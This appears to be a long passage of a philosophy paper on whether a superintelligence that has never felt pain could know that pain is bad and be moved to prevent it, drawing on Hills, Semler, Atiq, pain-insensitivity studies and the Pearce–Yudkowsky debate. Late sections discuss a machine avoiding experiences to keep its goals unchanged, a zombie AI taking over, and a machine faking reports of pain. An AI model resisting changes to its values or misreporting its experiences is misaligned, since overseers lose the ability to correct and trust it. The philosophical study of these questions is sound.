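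Philosophers are less sure that people can rely on testimony about morality. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses several explanations of why trusting others about moral matters seems odd, or even wrong. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or testimony cannot pass it on. Or perhaps it can, but people should still not rely on it, because they ought to use their own moral understanding or because relying on others would damage their character.

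By hypothesis, the cook knows that pain is bad, so the cook has moral knowledge to pass on. Even if the worries about understanding and character are correct, a listener may come to know what the speaker knows. The machine would therefore stay ignorant only if something prevented it from learning this from the cook.

The word "bad" might be one obstacle. If Rawlette is right that people get the concept of badness from unpleasant feelings, the machine can learn that the sentence "Burns are bad" is true only without fully understanding it, like someone who signs a statement in a foreign language because a lawyer says it is accurate. If Ball and Tye are right about concepts, the machine can mean by "bad" what the cook means, and this obstacle disappears.

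Disagreement also makes much moral testimony hard to trust. If one friend says that eating meat is wrong and another says it is fine, a listener has no easy way to tell which friend knows. Testimony about pain seems more trustworthy than most moral testimony, because people disagree far less about whether burns are bad for those who have them, and the machine can probably tell from a scan whether the cook is sincere.

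### Knowing that a burn is bad and understanding why

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills describes Eleanor, who hears from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong and believes it without further thought. Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why.

Hills lists six abilities that such understanding requires, and Semler (2025) quotes the list in full in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Someone who understands why it was wrong to burn the cook can follow an explanation of why it was wrong and give one in their own words. They can conclude from the relevant facts that it was wrong, and can identify those facts when they know only that it was wrong. They can also make both inferences in similar cases, such as a scald from a kettle.

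The superintelligence can explain that a hot stove causes pain, that pain is bad, and that nobody had a good enough reason to cause it. It can give similar explanations for scalds, electric shocks and poisons.

The difficulty comes one step further back. If someone asks why pain is bad, the cook can say "Because it feels like this", with the burn in mind. The machine can say "Because of how it feels", but it does not know how it feels. It can follow a rule that anything that feels the way burns do is bad, but it got this rule from the cook and could not have seen for itself that the rule was right. So it seems to understand why it is wrong to burn people but not why pain is bad, which is what Kahane's agent learns from her first pain. (If nothing explains why pain is bad, there is nothing more to understand, and the cook has no advantage here.)

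Some critics think Hills separates understanding too sharply from knowledge. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, argues that understanding why an act is wrong is knowing why it is wrong, and that understanding comes in degrees. If so, the machine begins to understand why burns are bad, though not very well, as soon as the cook tells it that they are bad because of how they feel. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience in achieving it. The machine may well be able to tell right from wrong about burns, but if Sliwa's objection is correct, passing Hills's tests does not show that it understands pain as well as the cook does.

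Hills thinks understanding matters because a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One’s Own Moral Compass*) and does not merely have access to one. The machine has access to the moral compasses of billions of people, and it can sometimes correct their judgments. Suppose people tell it that pain is bad but that boiling lobsters alive is harmless. If it finds that lobsters feel pain, it can reply that people are wrong about lobsters. But if everyone had told it that pain was good, it could not have corrected them, except perhaps by noticing how hard they tried to avoid pain.

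According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath both argue that people who defer to others about morality cannot act in a morally worthy way. Philosophy, et cetera's *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but finds no reason to think that ignoring it would help them understand more. A superintelligence that has never suffered would not understand pain better if it stopped listening to people who had felt it. Fileva, in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate distrust of moral testimony but argues that all the main reasons given for distrust fail, including those that appeal to understanding and to feeling.

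Even if Hills is right about Eleanor, her objection is that Eleanor lacks understanding, not knowledge. Anyone who uses this objection to defend BADNESS has to say that the machine knows that burns are bad but does not understand why, which is weaker than the original claim.

### Working it out from a theory

The machine would not need the cook's testimony if it could conclude from a moral theory that the cook's pain is bad. One such theory, which would fit Kammerer's view, is that it is bad for people not to get what they strongly want. The machine knows that the cook wants the pain of the burn to stop.

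But if pain is bad because of how it feels, this theory gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and it will sometimes give the wrong answer. A newborn in pain or a confused patient waking from surgery may not have any definite desires, so the theory might imply that their pain is hardly bad. The machine could add a rule to cover such cases, but it would probably get the rule from people who know what pain is like.

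The machine could also reason from people's agreement. Almost everyone who has had a serious burn thinks the pain was bad, including people who disagree about nearly everything else in ethics, and perhaps the best explanation is that they have all noticed the same thing. But evolution might also explain why they agree, so this inference gives the machine little reason to believe the cook if it did not already have one.

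### Moral concepts and moral reasons without consciousness

Semler argues that a mind without consciousness could be a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She imagines that computer scientists recruit philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent, but cannot make the robot conscious. A moral agent must be able to act intentionally, which she thinks requires beliefs, desires and intentions but no feelings. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, for example, need not feel anything in wanting it.

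A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Semler takes having a concept to be, roughly, the ability to use it accurately and appropriately, so a person can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. She accepts that nobody fully possesses the concept of pain without having felt pain. But she says that people think about others' pain using a third-personal concept, and that a moral agent could manage with this one. The agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects what they do, and that causing pain is bad. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

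Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light from whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw about colours. But he thinks she cannot grasp why some colours make people calm and others make them tired or happy, because these effects depend on how the colours look. Semler replies that having a concept requires less than Rodogno thinks. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people and what happens in their brains when it does. She might even work out that red suggests anger, since it is the colour of fire and blood.

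This is a good reply, but the blind woman would presumably learn much of this from sighted people. Semler similarly includes "causing pain is bad" among the things her unfeeling agent knows. The agent could have learned this from the cook, but Semler's argument about concepts does not show that the agent could have discovered it alone. Lee would deny that it could, since he thinks a purely functional concept of pain is arguably not enough to know that pain is bad.

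Semler then considers responsiveness to moral reasons, which she divides into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and changing one's decisions in response. In her example, Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or a slower path and injure nobody. He must notice that the quick path would cause an injury, count that against taking it, and be able to choose the slower one. The superintelligence could do all this without feeling anything, as long as it already believed that an injury or a pain counts against an action.

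Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler agrees that people often do, but says feelings can also mislead them. If someone made a series of sensitive moral decisions and it turned out that no feelings had influenced her, Semler thinks nobody would conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. That seems right, though people might still wonder how she came to recognise those reasons.

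### Whether some feeling is needed for moral understanding

Semler thinks none of Hills's six abilities requires consciousness, because all six are abilities to reason and explain. She also considers Elisa Aaltola's view that moral agents need affective empathy, which involves feeling what others feel. Aaltola's evidence is that psychopaths are good at working out what other people feel but do not share those feelings. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, or may behave badly because they are poor at governing themselves.

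She adds that people often understand things they have not been through. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally, and people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. She quotes Lidal Dror, who wrote of oppressed people that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, "rather than what exactly the hurt feels like".

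However, everyone in these examples has felt something. Véliz accepts that people can empathise with pains they have never had, but she thinks they need some sense of what pleasure and pain are to be competent moral agents. This is a serious objection, and Semler concedes that her own claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

Semler replies that a little experience is a poor guide to what other people go through. Mel, who has felt ordinary sadness, cannot understand depression by extrapolating from that sadness, and a depressed person could fairly criticise her for thinking she can. Semler also asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough for understanding wrongness, and why having felt something unpleasant would help anyone to understand the rest of morality.

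The example of Mel does not quite answer Véliz, because Mel's sadness may be enough for her to see that depression is bad, even if it tells her very little about what depression is like. Similarly, people do not know how an octopus's suffering feels, but they assume it is unpleasant, and they know from their own lives what it is for an experience to be unpleasant. The superintelligence can make the same assumption, but it does not know what it is for an experience to be unpleasant. Semler's first question is harder to answer, because the machine may already know from testimony that unpleasant experiences are bad.

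### Pain as evidence

In *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value* (2021), Emad Atiq agrees with Conee that acquaintance is a form of knowledge, and adds that, like other knowledge, it is worth having for its own sake.

In one argument, Atiq claims that Mary loses some of her knowledge when she returns to her room after seeing red, though she keeps her new beliefs and can recognise red and perhaps picture it. He imagines a procedure that splits her mind in two just after she has formed the belief "This is what redness is like". Her left brain keeps the belief but has no experience of red. The belief is still justified, because the right brain, which caused it, is still seeing red. Atiq thinks that the left-brain Mary would nevertheless find that she knew less than before. Since she would still have the belief and its justification, he concludes that she would have lost her acquaintance with redness,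 and that this acquaintance was knowledge.

Atiq then argues that when people are in pain, the pain itself is their evidence that pain is bad. Someone who is asked how he knows that a shirt is green can say that he sees that it is green. If he is asked how he knows that pain is bad, "I feel that pain is bad" sounds like a mere opinion, and he may be unable to think of a better answer. Psychologists call this inability to justify a moral conviction "moral dumbfounding", although Atiq knows of no studies of it that concern anything as basic as the badness of pain. He explains the inability by saying that people's evidence is a sensation, which they cannot put into a sentence.

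If Atiq is right, the cook can tell the machine that the burn is bad but cannot give it the evidence the cook has. Similarly, someone who reads that a jury has found a man guilty may know that he is guilty without having seen the exhibits that convinced the jury. Atiq does not claim that pain is the only evidence that pain is bad. He says his belief is still well supported when he is not in pain, although his evidence is especially good when he is. So a machine with weaker evidence might still know that pain is bad.

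Atiq's argument from dumbfounding is also open to doubt. If asked why pain is bad, most people would probably say "Because it hurts", which seems no worse an answer than "I can see that it's green". Atiq could reply that this answer merely points to the pain. But people may also be unable to say how they know that two and two make four, and nobody concludes from this that their evidence is a sensation.

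Atiq also defends the old idea that people who are indifferent to others' suffering are ignorant of something. Suffering includes a felt aversion to pain, so anyone directly acquainted with the cook's suffering would feel the cook's aversion and want the pain to stop. But nobody is acquainted with another person's suffering in this way, and Atiq admits that this is as true of kind people as of callous ones. If a second cook burns a hand, the first cook is not acquainted with that pain either. The first cook's advantage over the machine is having felt a similar pain, so it matters how much a similar pain can teach.

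### What sharing a pain teaches

Atiq and Duncan, in *I Feel Your Pain*, ask what it would take for one person to feel another's pain. Two people might have the same pain, or separate pains that feel alike, and either the overlap or the likeness might be only partial. Conjoined twins who share brain tissue might feel parts of the same pain, and a person's perfect duplicate might have a pain exactly like theirs. Ordinary people have pains that are only partly alike, as when two friends get sunburnt together.

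Atiq and Duncan do not think people need to share a pain to know that it is bad. Someone who has been in pain before and learns that a friend is in similar pain can understand why the friend thinks pain is bad, without feeling any pain at the time. Sharing the pain gives them more detailed knowledge, but much of it fades when the experience ends. Atiq and Duncan compare this to eating an exotic fruit again after a long time, which can feel like being reminded of something forgotten. They also think that people who share a pain help for better reasons. They consider it commendable to help without feeling anything, but doubt that someone who does so is acting for all the right reasons.

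Atiq and Duncan's example is someone who has felt pain in the past, so it does not show that a superintelligence that has never suffered could know as much. What the superintelligence would miss depends partly on why detailed knowledge of pain fades. If the only reason is that human memory cannot hold so much detail, the details may be ordinary truths, and a superintelligence could perhaps learn them from a long enough description, as Dennett supposed. Atiq and Duncan prefer the explanation that knowledge gained through acquaintance has a different form from knowledge of truths, and that nobody can fully translate one into the other. If so, the superintelligence could not learn all of that detail from a description of any length.

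Atiq and Duncan also discuss the philosopher Colin Marshall's comparison with blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they do not consciously see. Someone with perfectly reliable blindsight would know where the chairs were in a room without any visual experience of them. Marshall says that she would not be "in touch" with the chairs, and that someone who knows about another person's pain without feeling pain is similarly not in touch with it. Atiq and Duncan agree that she lacks something worth having, but they object that people who share a pain are acquainted only with their own, so it is unclear how they are in touch with anyone else's. The comparison fits the superintelligence well, but it gives little support to BADNESS, because the woman with blindsight does know where the chairs are.

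### People who have never felt physical pain

The closest human counterparts of the superintelligence are people with congenital insensitivity to pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested how well these people judge the pain of others. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the twelve patients had been largely insensitive to pain all over their bodies since birth. They did not grimace or pull away when the researchers pricked and pinched them or exposed their skin to temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. The fault was in the nerve fibres that carry pain signals, not in the brain.

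The patients and a large group of healthy people rated, from 1 to 10, the pain of various situations, including a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged pain from facial expressions. In a third task, they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar, without seeing the injured person's face or hearing any cries.

The patients rated the pain in the described situations much as the healthy people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But they gave lower and more variable pain ratings to the accidents in the video clips, and had weaker emotional reactions to them. Patients with more emotional empathy tended to rate the injured people's pain higher, while the healthy people's ratings were not related to their empathy.

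These results suggest that people can learn from others how the pain of dental drilling compares with that of a mosquito bite. The patients did worse when they had to judge from the accident alone. The superintelligence would not have this problem, because it knows what every injury does to the nerves. The connection with empathy is less encouraging, because the patients may have used other feelings to make up for the pain they had never felt, and the superintelligence has no feelings.

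Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron later scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen healthy people. According to a description of the method quoted in Shock MD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), the participants looked at body parts in painful situations and at faces in pain, and tried to imagine how the person felt. The researchers expected two regions, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, to respond less in the patients. These regions respond both when people feel pain and when they see others in pain, and one theory was that people understand another person's pain by automatically simulating it there.

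The insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded normally in the patients. According to Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, the researchers suggested that these regions respond to the emotional significance of what people see. Grief and social exclusion also activate them, so the patients may have drawn on experiences of that kind. Empathy scores predicted activity in regions that help people take another person's perspective, but only in the patients. The healthy people became more physically aroused when the insula and mid-cingulate cortex were more active, but the patients did not.

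Later work has made such scans harder to interpret. NOI Group's *hard to ignore* quotes a study in which researchers applied normally painful stimuli to two people who could not feel pain. The brain regions that usually respond to such stimuli responded normally in both. Activity in these regions therefore does not show that someone is in pain, so the earlier scans do not show that the patients felt anything like pain when they saw it in others. Imaging Technology News (2016) quotes the neuroscientist John Wood as saying that nobody had yet established a causal relationship between neuronal activity and the sensation of pain.

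Other researchers have temporarily reduced pain in people who can normally feel it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* found that hypnosis to reduce pain also weakened the brain's response to other people's pain. It also suggested that the brains of people born without pain may have developed differently, and so may not be a good guide to how empathy works in everyone else. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, found that a placebo painkiller did not reduce empathy in a way specific to bodily sensation. Even if most people use their own pain to judge the pain of others, the superintelligence might be able to judge it another way.

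A greater problem is that the patients have felt fear, grief and discomfort. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* notes that they probably shed emotional tears, and *Pain suffering and the self* reports that they feel distress when they see images of injuries. So they are more like Kahane's agent than like the unfeeling superintelligence. Véliz can say they already have the sense of pleasure and pain that she thinks moral agents need.

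The rating tasks also measured how painful the patients thought something was, not whether they thought that pain was bad. Someone who has never felt pain could learn what other people find painful and still not understand why pain is bad.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could ask people with congenital insensitivity to pain about the badness of pain, for example whether it is wrong to hurt someone who will not be injured and will soon forget the pain, or how much money it would be worth giving up to spare a stranger an hour of toothache. If the patients saw nothing wrong with pain that did no damage, Kahane's view would gain some support. If they gave the same answers and reasons as other people, that would suggest people can learn that pain is bad without feeling physical pain. That result would not count against Véliz, though, because the patients have had other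 unpleasant experiences.

A patient who gained the ability to feel pain could provide better evidence. She might say that she had always known pain was bad and had only now learned how it felt, or that she had been repeating what others said and had not seen what was bad about it. Neither report would be decisive, because people can be wrong about what they used to know, but the second would fit Kahane's argument well.

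Philosophers could also make progress without such a patient. Someone who thinks feeling pain is necessary could answer Semler's questions by showing that pain provides irreplaceable evidence of its badness. Atiq has argued only that pain is especially good evidence. Someone who thinks feeling pain is unnecessary could produce a convincing moral theory that implies pain is bad without relying on anything people learned from feeling it.

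The superintelligence itself would make the best test because, unlike any patient, it has never felt anything. Before engineers gave it a burn, it could record how bad it thought burns were and how much it would be worth giving up to prevent one. If its answers stayed the same afterwards, the cook's testimony had probably been enough to teach it how bad burns are, though perhaps not why. If it now thought burns were much worse, it might have learned something nobody had been able to tell it. But the burn might also have given it a new desire to avoid burns, so the change in its answers would not by itself show whether it knew more or only wanted something different.

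## Whether knowing that pain is bad would make it care

CONCERN, the last of the four steps, is the claim that anyone who knew that pain is bad would be moved to prevent it. Many people seem to know that pain is bad and do nothing about it, so the claim needs an argument.

### Judging that something is bad and wanting to prevent it

*Motivational internalism* is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that something is bad, or that they ought to do something, without having some motivation to act accordingly. *Motivational externalism* is the view that such judgements motivate people only in combination with something else, such as sympathy or a desire to do what is right. (The internalism that Kahane attacked is a different view, about which facts give people reasons.)

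The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the dispute with a woman called Jones, who is protesting outside an abortion clinic when someone convinces her that abortion is permissible. Everyone would expect her to stop. Michael Smith thinks internalism explains this best, because it makes the change in motivation part of the change in judgement. An externalist can say that Jones is a decent person who wants to do what is right, so she acts differently once she changes her mind about what that is.

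The motivation may be weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, internalists allow that stronger desires can outweigh a moral motive, and contemporary philosophers reject the view, which J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, that anyone who truly knew the good would pursue it whatever else they wanted. Bostrom likewise points out that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. So CONCERN could be true and still make little difference. For example, a superintelligence with a slight wish to prevent burns and an overwhelming wish to count grains of sand would burn the cook if doing so helped it count the grains.

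Philosophers usually test internalism on the *amoralist*, who seems to make moral judgements but has no motivation to act on them. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists give psychopaths and depressed people as everyday examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a less extreme case, a woman who decides, after twenty years of working to help the sick and poor, that she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to help them but no longer feels any inclination to. Internalists tend to reply that a supposed amoralist either does not understand moral words or does not mean them, like a criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge that what he did was "wrong".

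Roskies argued that some patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain, are real amoralists. They reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act on their answers, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli. She took this as evidence that they had no motivation. Critics replied that these patients do have some motivation, or that they do not really have moral beliefs. Such evidence is unlikely to settle the matter, because an internalist can always make the second reply and treat a lack of motivation as a sign that the judgement was not genuine.

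Dung uses this point to argue against the hope that a superintelligence would be good if internalism is true. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. Internalism allows for this and implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong. It is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not predict what an intelligent machine will want. Specialists in metaethics are also divided over internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of them accepted or leaned towards it, and 45% accepted or leaned towards externalism.

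Internalism implies that a machine with no motivation to prevent burns does not sincerely judge that they are bad. This does not support BADNESS, because the same would be true of a machine that had felt a thousand burns and remained indifferent. Some internalists hold that a belief can count as moral if beliefs of that kind motivate people in the believer's community. On this version, a machine that had learned the word "bad" from people might make a genuine moral judgement about the cook's burn without wanting to do anything about it.

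### From "my pain is bad" to "anyone's pain is bad"

Suppose engineers make the superintelligence feel the pain of a burn, and it judges the pain to be bad and wants it to stop. To care about the cook, it would still need to conclude that the cook's pain is bad too, and to want to prevent it.

If Lee is right that a burn is bad because of how it feels, the superintelligence could easily conclude that pain is bad no matter who feels it. The cook's burn feels much the same, and nothing in the feeling depends on whose it is. But "bad" might only mean bad for whoever has the burn. An egoist can agree that each person's pain is bad for that person and still see no reason to prevent any pain but their own, just as a chess player can know that losing a queen is bad for her opponent and still take it.

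The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, has argued that egoism is irrational because science describes the world from no particular point of view, so everybody's experiences are equally real. He imagines Jane, who wants a hamburger but would enjoy it only slightly more than a veggie burger. The animal suffers terribly when someone cuts its throat. Pearce thinks that if Jane really took up the scientific point of view, she would act on the animal's preference because it is stronger than hers.

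Jane may care more about what happens to her without thinking that her pleasure is more real than the animal's pain, just as people want the potholes in their own street filled first without believing that other streets are less real. She would be mistaken if she did think her pleasure was more real, but Pearce needs a further argument to show that she should care equally about equally real things.

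People who have suffered and are still cruel are a problem for both steps. Consider a man whose father beat him and who now beats his own son. He knows what a beating feels like as well as anyone does. He may think beatings matter only when they happen to him, in which case he has not taken the first step. Or he may believe that his son's pain is as bad as his own was and hit him anyway, in which case he has taken the first step but not the second. An internalist can say that the man has some motivation to stop but his anger is stronger.

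That reply works less well for a torturer who chooses a method because he remembers how much it hurt. His own experience helps him cause the suffering he wants, and he shows no desire to spare the victim. So even if a superintelligence had to feel pain to know that pain is bad, that experience might not be enough to make it kind.

### Pearce's case that indifference is ignorance

Pearce would say that the torturer does not fully know what he is doing. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) considers the objection that some sociopaths score well on intelligence tests and know that their victims suffer, but do not care. Pearce replies that a mind can represent other minds more or less adequately. It may represent their formal properties, such as what causes them to cry out, without representing what their experiences are like. On this view, a sociopath knows that his victim suffers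 in roughly the way that Mary, inside her room, knows that tomatoes look red to other people.

Pearce thinks ordinary people have the same defect to a lesser degree, and he suggests that by the standards of a better mind "we're all quasi-sociopaths". Each person feels like the centre of the world, and natural selection favoured this illusion because it helped their ancestors to reproduce. He considers the inability to grasp another being's point of view both a moral failing and "an epistemic limitation", a failure to know something about the world.

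That better mind would be a *full-spectrum superintelligence*, which has mastered both the formal and the subjective properties of minds. Pearce's model for it is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a far more general version of this ability. It would feel the cook's burn as its own, so Pearce thinks it could not wantonly hurt the cook. If he is right, both steps happen at once, because the superintelligence would not need to infer that the cook's pain matters and would have the same motive to end it as to end its own pain.

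However, pain gives whoever feels it a motive to stop feeling it, and helping the cook is only one way to do that. A nurse who felt every patient's pain might leave nursing. A superintelligence could stop looking at the cook, or remove its capacity to share pain. Pearce could say that it would then no longer be full-spectrum, since it would have made itself ignorant. But it might still prefer ignorance to feeling the pain, and its intelligence would make it better at finding ways to avoid that pain.

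Even if a full-spectrum superintelligence did care, the cook might not like the result. Pearce says it might turn the matter in a person's body into a blissful "smart angel", and he doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to keep existing in their present form.

Pearce calls an AI with no conscious experience a digital zombie, though he does not mean that it resembles a human being, as philosophical zombies usually do. In his view, it can neither know about suffering nor care about it. Its programmers might set it to fill the universe with bliss or with misery, and it would not understand the difference. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020), he writes that sentience is "literally inconceivable to a digital zombie", which cannot even know that it is one. He compares such a machine to someone constitutionally unable to grasp basic arithmetic, and doubts that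 either deserves to be called generally intelligent.

Pearce's *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence* counts large language models as zombies. He conjectures that brains use quantum effects to combine many processes into one conscious mind, and that ordinary computers cannot do this. He acknowledges that few researchers share this view, but his claim about indifference does not depend on it, because that claim applies to any machine without experience.

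Gordon Worley, commenting on *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a reprint of part of Pearce's 2012 paper, objected that people empathise because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and others, whereas a superintelligence might model others differently and feel nothing. Another commenter replied that such a mind would not be full-spectrum, but conceded that a zombie AI could still take over the world. So even if Pearce is right that such an AI would not be intelligent in the fullest sense, people could still be in danger from it.

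### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Pearce debated this on LessWrong with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence could destroy humanity, in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88's *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013). Yudkowsky asked Pearce to consider a paperclip maximiser that has an accurate model of which actions lead to which outcomes and always chooses the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It feels no pleasure or pain, but it can model people who do, as precisely as it needs to, without rebuilding itself to be like them.

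Pearce thought that discovering suffering would have to change such a machine's goals. Yudkowsky replied that learning a fact would then at some point have to override the machine's design and change how it acted, and he could find no such point. When the machine learns about suffering, its model improves and it predicts people's behaviour better, but it still chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

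Yudkowsky thinks that suffering matters, that moral claims are true or false, and that a universe full of happiness really is better than one full of paperclips. But on his view, calling something "better" means measuring it against a particular standard. The paperclip maximiser would be an amoralist that could apply this standard correctly without wanting to meet it, just as an atheist can work out whether a meal is kosher without wanting to keep kosher.

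Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce found this so hard to accept. In his account, part of what happens in the brain when someone is happy or in pain is in effect an instruction to seek the happiness or end the pain. People cannot tell by introspection that it is an instruction, so the feeling seems compelling in itself. When they imagine a mind that truly knows pain, they give it the same instruction, so the mind they imagine wants the pain to stop. He added that if truly knowing a state meant coming under its control, nobody could know what it is like to be a conscious lover of paperclips without starting to make them.

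Pearce answered that pain differs from paperclips. He agreed that a human being could be made to adore paperclips, perhaps with electrodes in the brain's reward centres. But a clever enough person would discover that paperclips seemed valuable only because his thoughts about them were connected to his pleasure and pain centres. If a surgeon cut the connection, he would stop caring about paperclips. Agony, Pearce argued, is bad in itself. He concluded that pleasure and pain are the world's own measure of value, and that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture has not understood it.

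This is a reasonable thing to say to a person who loves paperclips because they delight him, but paperclips do not delight Yudkowsky's machine, so it has no connection between paperclips and delight to discover or cut. Pearce said he had originally thought Yudkowsky meant a machine without consciousness, and had been confused by the suggestion that it could understand feelings. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the word "understand". Yudkowsky thinks a mind understands pain if it can predict everything about it, while Pearce thinks it must also know how pain feels. But they agree that a machine without feelings could go on making paperclips.

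They do disagree about a machine that has feelings. Other people in the discussion suggested that if the machine simulated a person in enough detail, the simulation might really suffer. One of them added that this would not change what the machine did unless the suffering part could influence its plans. If Mørch is right about the power of pain, that part would try to end its suffering, but it might be unable to, like a paralysed person trying to pull a hand away.

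Pearce himself provided some evidence that feeling and motivation can occur separately. He mentioned that opioid drugs can produce bliss without desire, and that stimulating the dopamine system can produce desire without pleasure. He was arguing that happiness is more than motivation, but if a person can feel bliss and want nothing, perhaps a machine could feel agony and want nothing. Yudkowsky replied that people who have taken heroin want to take it again, so the bliss motivates them later. Neither showed that every possible mind would respond to its feelings as humans do.

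Someone can care a great deal about suffering without sharing Pearce's confidence. In *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), an interviewer asked Alan Dawrst, who wrote mainly about how to reduce suffering, why people should care about anyone's suffering but their own. Dawrst had no argument to offer a paperclip maximiser, and could say only that many people do care and that he was thankful for it.

### Whether the machine would try to feel pain

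The futurist Adam Ford has argued that a superintelligence would notice the gap in its knowledge and fill it. It might do so after reading that people who have felt pain claim to know something they cannot put into words. It could not confirm this by studying their brains, and it might suspect that it was missing something important. Since it could redesign itself, it would give itself the capacity to feel so that it could find out.

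A superintelligence could learn from millions of reports that people seem to have something it lacks, even if it had no idea what that was like. Pearce would object that a zombie could never notice this gap, because it cannot conceive of sentience. But people born blind know that others have a sense they lack, although they cannot imagine colours.

A superintelligence that knew it had never felt pain might still not try to find out what pain feels like. An agent can know that it lacks some piece of knowledge and have no need to acquire it, just as most people have no need to know what each brand of washing powder tastes like. Feeling a burn for the first time would probably not correct any of the superintelligence's predictions about a cook who gets burned, so it would have no practical use for the experience unless one of its goals depended on it.

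The machine might also have a reason to avoid feeling anything. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it normally has a reason to prevent changes to them. If feeling pain would make a paperclip maximiser care about suffering, as Pearce believes, it would then make fewer paperclips. It therefore has more reason to avoid pain if pain is more likely to improve its values. It could perhaps reduce the risk by building a separate machine to feel the pain and report back, but then it would have only testimony about what pain is like.

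Bostrom mentions exceptions. An agent might already want to be motivated by compassion, or other agents might refuse to cooperate with it until it changed its goals. People could therefore, in principle, refuse to trust a machine until it had felt pain. They would need a way to check that it had, because a machine that had studied human accounts of burns could convincingly describe being burned without ever having felt it.

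### Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised a different difficulty about choosing new kinds of experience. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some experiences teach people something they could not have imagined, such as the taste of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Others change what people care about most. Paul calls an experience that does both *transformative*, and her main example is having a child. She argues that nobody can rationally choose such an experience in the usual way, by comparing how good their life would be with and without it, because they do not know what it would be like and would judge it afterwards by different preferences.

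A first burn would be an extreme example of a transformative experience for a superintelligence that has never felt anything. Some of Paul's critics reply that people can often learn about a new experience from similar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling may know something about being a parent, and someone who has eaten green and red grapes can guess what a yellow one is like. The Encyclopedia adds that this reply is weakest for someone who gains a new sense, because they may have had no similar enough experience. The superintelligence has the same problem, since it has had no experiences to compare with a burn.

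Other critics think testimony can be enough for a rational choice. The superintelligence has plenty of testimony about burns, nearly all of it unfavourable. This gives it good reason to expect that it would want a burn to stop, but not that it would be glad to have had one.

According to Bykvist's (2015) review of her book *Transformative Experience*, Paul does allow that people can rationally choose such an experience if they value discovering what it is like, whether it turns out to be good or bad. A machine that wanted only paperclips would not try pain, but one whose builders had given it this kind of curiosity might well do so.

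### What the experience would be worth

The machine might also want the experience because it would help it to make better decisions. Suppose that a machine wants to do whatever is best, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that pain is bad. It must choose between plan A, which brings some benefit and hurts many people, and plan B, which changes nothing. The plans have these values:

| | If pain is not bad | If pain is bad |
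|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | −100 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of plan A is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5. Plan B is worth 0, so the machine chooses A and hurts the people. It would do the same at any credence below 1 in 11 (about 9%).

Now suppose the machine can first have an experience that is certain to settle whether pain is bad. If it learns that pain is not bad, it will choose A and get 10. If it learns that pain is bad, it will choose B and get 0. The expected value is now 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, which is 5 more than before. The machine should therefore be willing to give up as much as 5 in expected value to have the experience.

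One downside is the burn itself, which is bad if pain is bad. The machine thinks there is a 5% chance that pain is bad, so the expected harm of a burn is 5% of the harm it would do in that case. This is less than 5 unless one burn is at least as bad as everything plan A would do if pain is bad. Paul's point still applies, since the machine cannot imagine how bad a burn would feel, but it only needs to be confident that one burn of its own would be less bad than the pain of all the people in plan A.

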